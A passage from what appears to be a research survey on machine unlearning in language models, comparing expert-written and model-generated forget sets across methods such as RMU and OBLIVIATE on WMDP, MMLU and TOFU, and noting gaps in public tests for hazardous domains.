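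The measure of recovery can also change the conclusion. Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model needed nine times as many tokens as the token-filtered model to recover on medical papers. But after roughly 16 million tokens of continued training, or 0.08% of the pretraining budget, the two models did about equally well on medical questions.

### Forget sets written by language models

Experts can't easily write a new forget set for every subject, so some researchers have language models write them. The choice of forget set affects how well a method appears to work, even if the test questions stay the same.

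Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, built a forget set from only the name of a subject. GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into ten subfields, listed topics for readers at four levels, from elementary school to PhD, and wrote 4,000 short textbook chapters. They kept the 20,000 longest sentences. Xu and colleagues instead had the target model write the text, on the theory that this text matches what the model has learned.

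Xu and colleagues compared these with other forget sets by applying RMU to Llama-3-8B:

| Forget set | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% |
| Written or chosen by experts | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% |
| Written by the target model | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% |
| Textbook chapters | 33.0% | 27.2% | 45.0% |
| Key facts listed from a keyword | 70.4% | 38.2% | 62.1% |
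| Selected from existing web text | 55.8% | 46.9% | 49.4% |

The target model's own text did about as well as the experts' in biology and slightly worse in cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the model's limited knowledge of cybersecurity, which lowers the quality of the text it generates on the subject.

I wouldn't put much weight on small differences between these rows. With the same model, method and kind of textbook data, Zhu and colleagues measured 49.2% in biology instead of 33.0%. With ELM and the experts' forget set, they measured 56.7%, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 32.2%. Xu and colleagues say they followed the earlier settings, so a detail such as how each group selected its final models may matter as much as the forget set.

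Zhu and colleagues also tested subjects closer to the hazardous material. With RMU on Mistral-7B, the experts' forget set and the textbook set both lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 30.9%. Accuracy on college biology fell from 72.9% to 60.4% with the experts' set, but only to 66.0% with the textbook set. With another method, representation rerouting, the textbook set did more damage. On a combined score for forgetting and general ability, the experts' sets scored higher in 9 of 12 combinations of subject, model and method.

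Xu and colleagues also treat Harry Potter as a domain, and there the generated text helped the model retain other knowledge. When they used gradient ascent with a term to preserve other knowledge, the score on that knowledge was 20.7 with text generated by the target model, 12.0 with the books themselves and 9.2 with textbook chapters. All three scores are far below the reference model's 74.5.

At the level of facts, Xu and colleagues had the target model paraphrase each statement in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. TOFU's *forget quality* runs from 0 to 1. It comes from a statistical test, and a high value means that the unlearned model's answers are hard to tell apart from those of a reference model that never saw the removed authors. The table shows the change from the official forget set to the paraphrased one:

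| Share of authors removed | RMU | OBLIVIATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.08 → 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

OBLIVIATE is an earlier method from the same group. Paraphrases improved forget quality for all five methods tested, but the jump to 0.92 was not typical. Retention changed by at most 0.02, except with gradient ascent on the two larger sets, where it fell to zero with the official data and to about 0.1 with the paraphrases.

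### What no public test covers

Several cells in the table of levels are still partly or wholly empty. The best domain-level tests use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous domain. No public test seems to cover a hazardous domain such as virology with separate scores for all its subfields. WMDP samples the worrying part of virology and MMLU samples the introductory part, but neither covers the large amount of material in between.

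The most important gap is in testing what a model should still know after a subfield is removed. A good test would match each hazardous biology question with a benign one of the same difficulty on a closely related topic. ConceptGuard has this design but leaves out the most dangerous subjects. The safe, expert-level biology questions that Diamant and colleagues used are closer to those subjects, but they aren't matched one to one with hazardous questions.

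Researchers have tested the removal of dangerous facts with paraphrased WMDP questions, but the thorough tests of reversal and inference use fictional characters, public figures and a space shuttle. It may be better not to publish such tests for dangerous facts, because a test of inference has to list the harmless facts that together reveal the dangerous one, and an attacker could use the same list.

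No public test compares removing a domain, a subfield and a list of facts from the same model, using the same hazardous questions each time. KnowledgeSmith compared levels, but they all concerned a single harmless fact.
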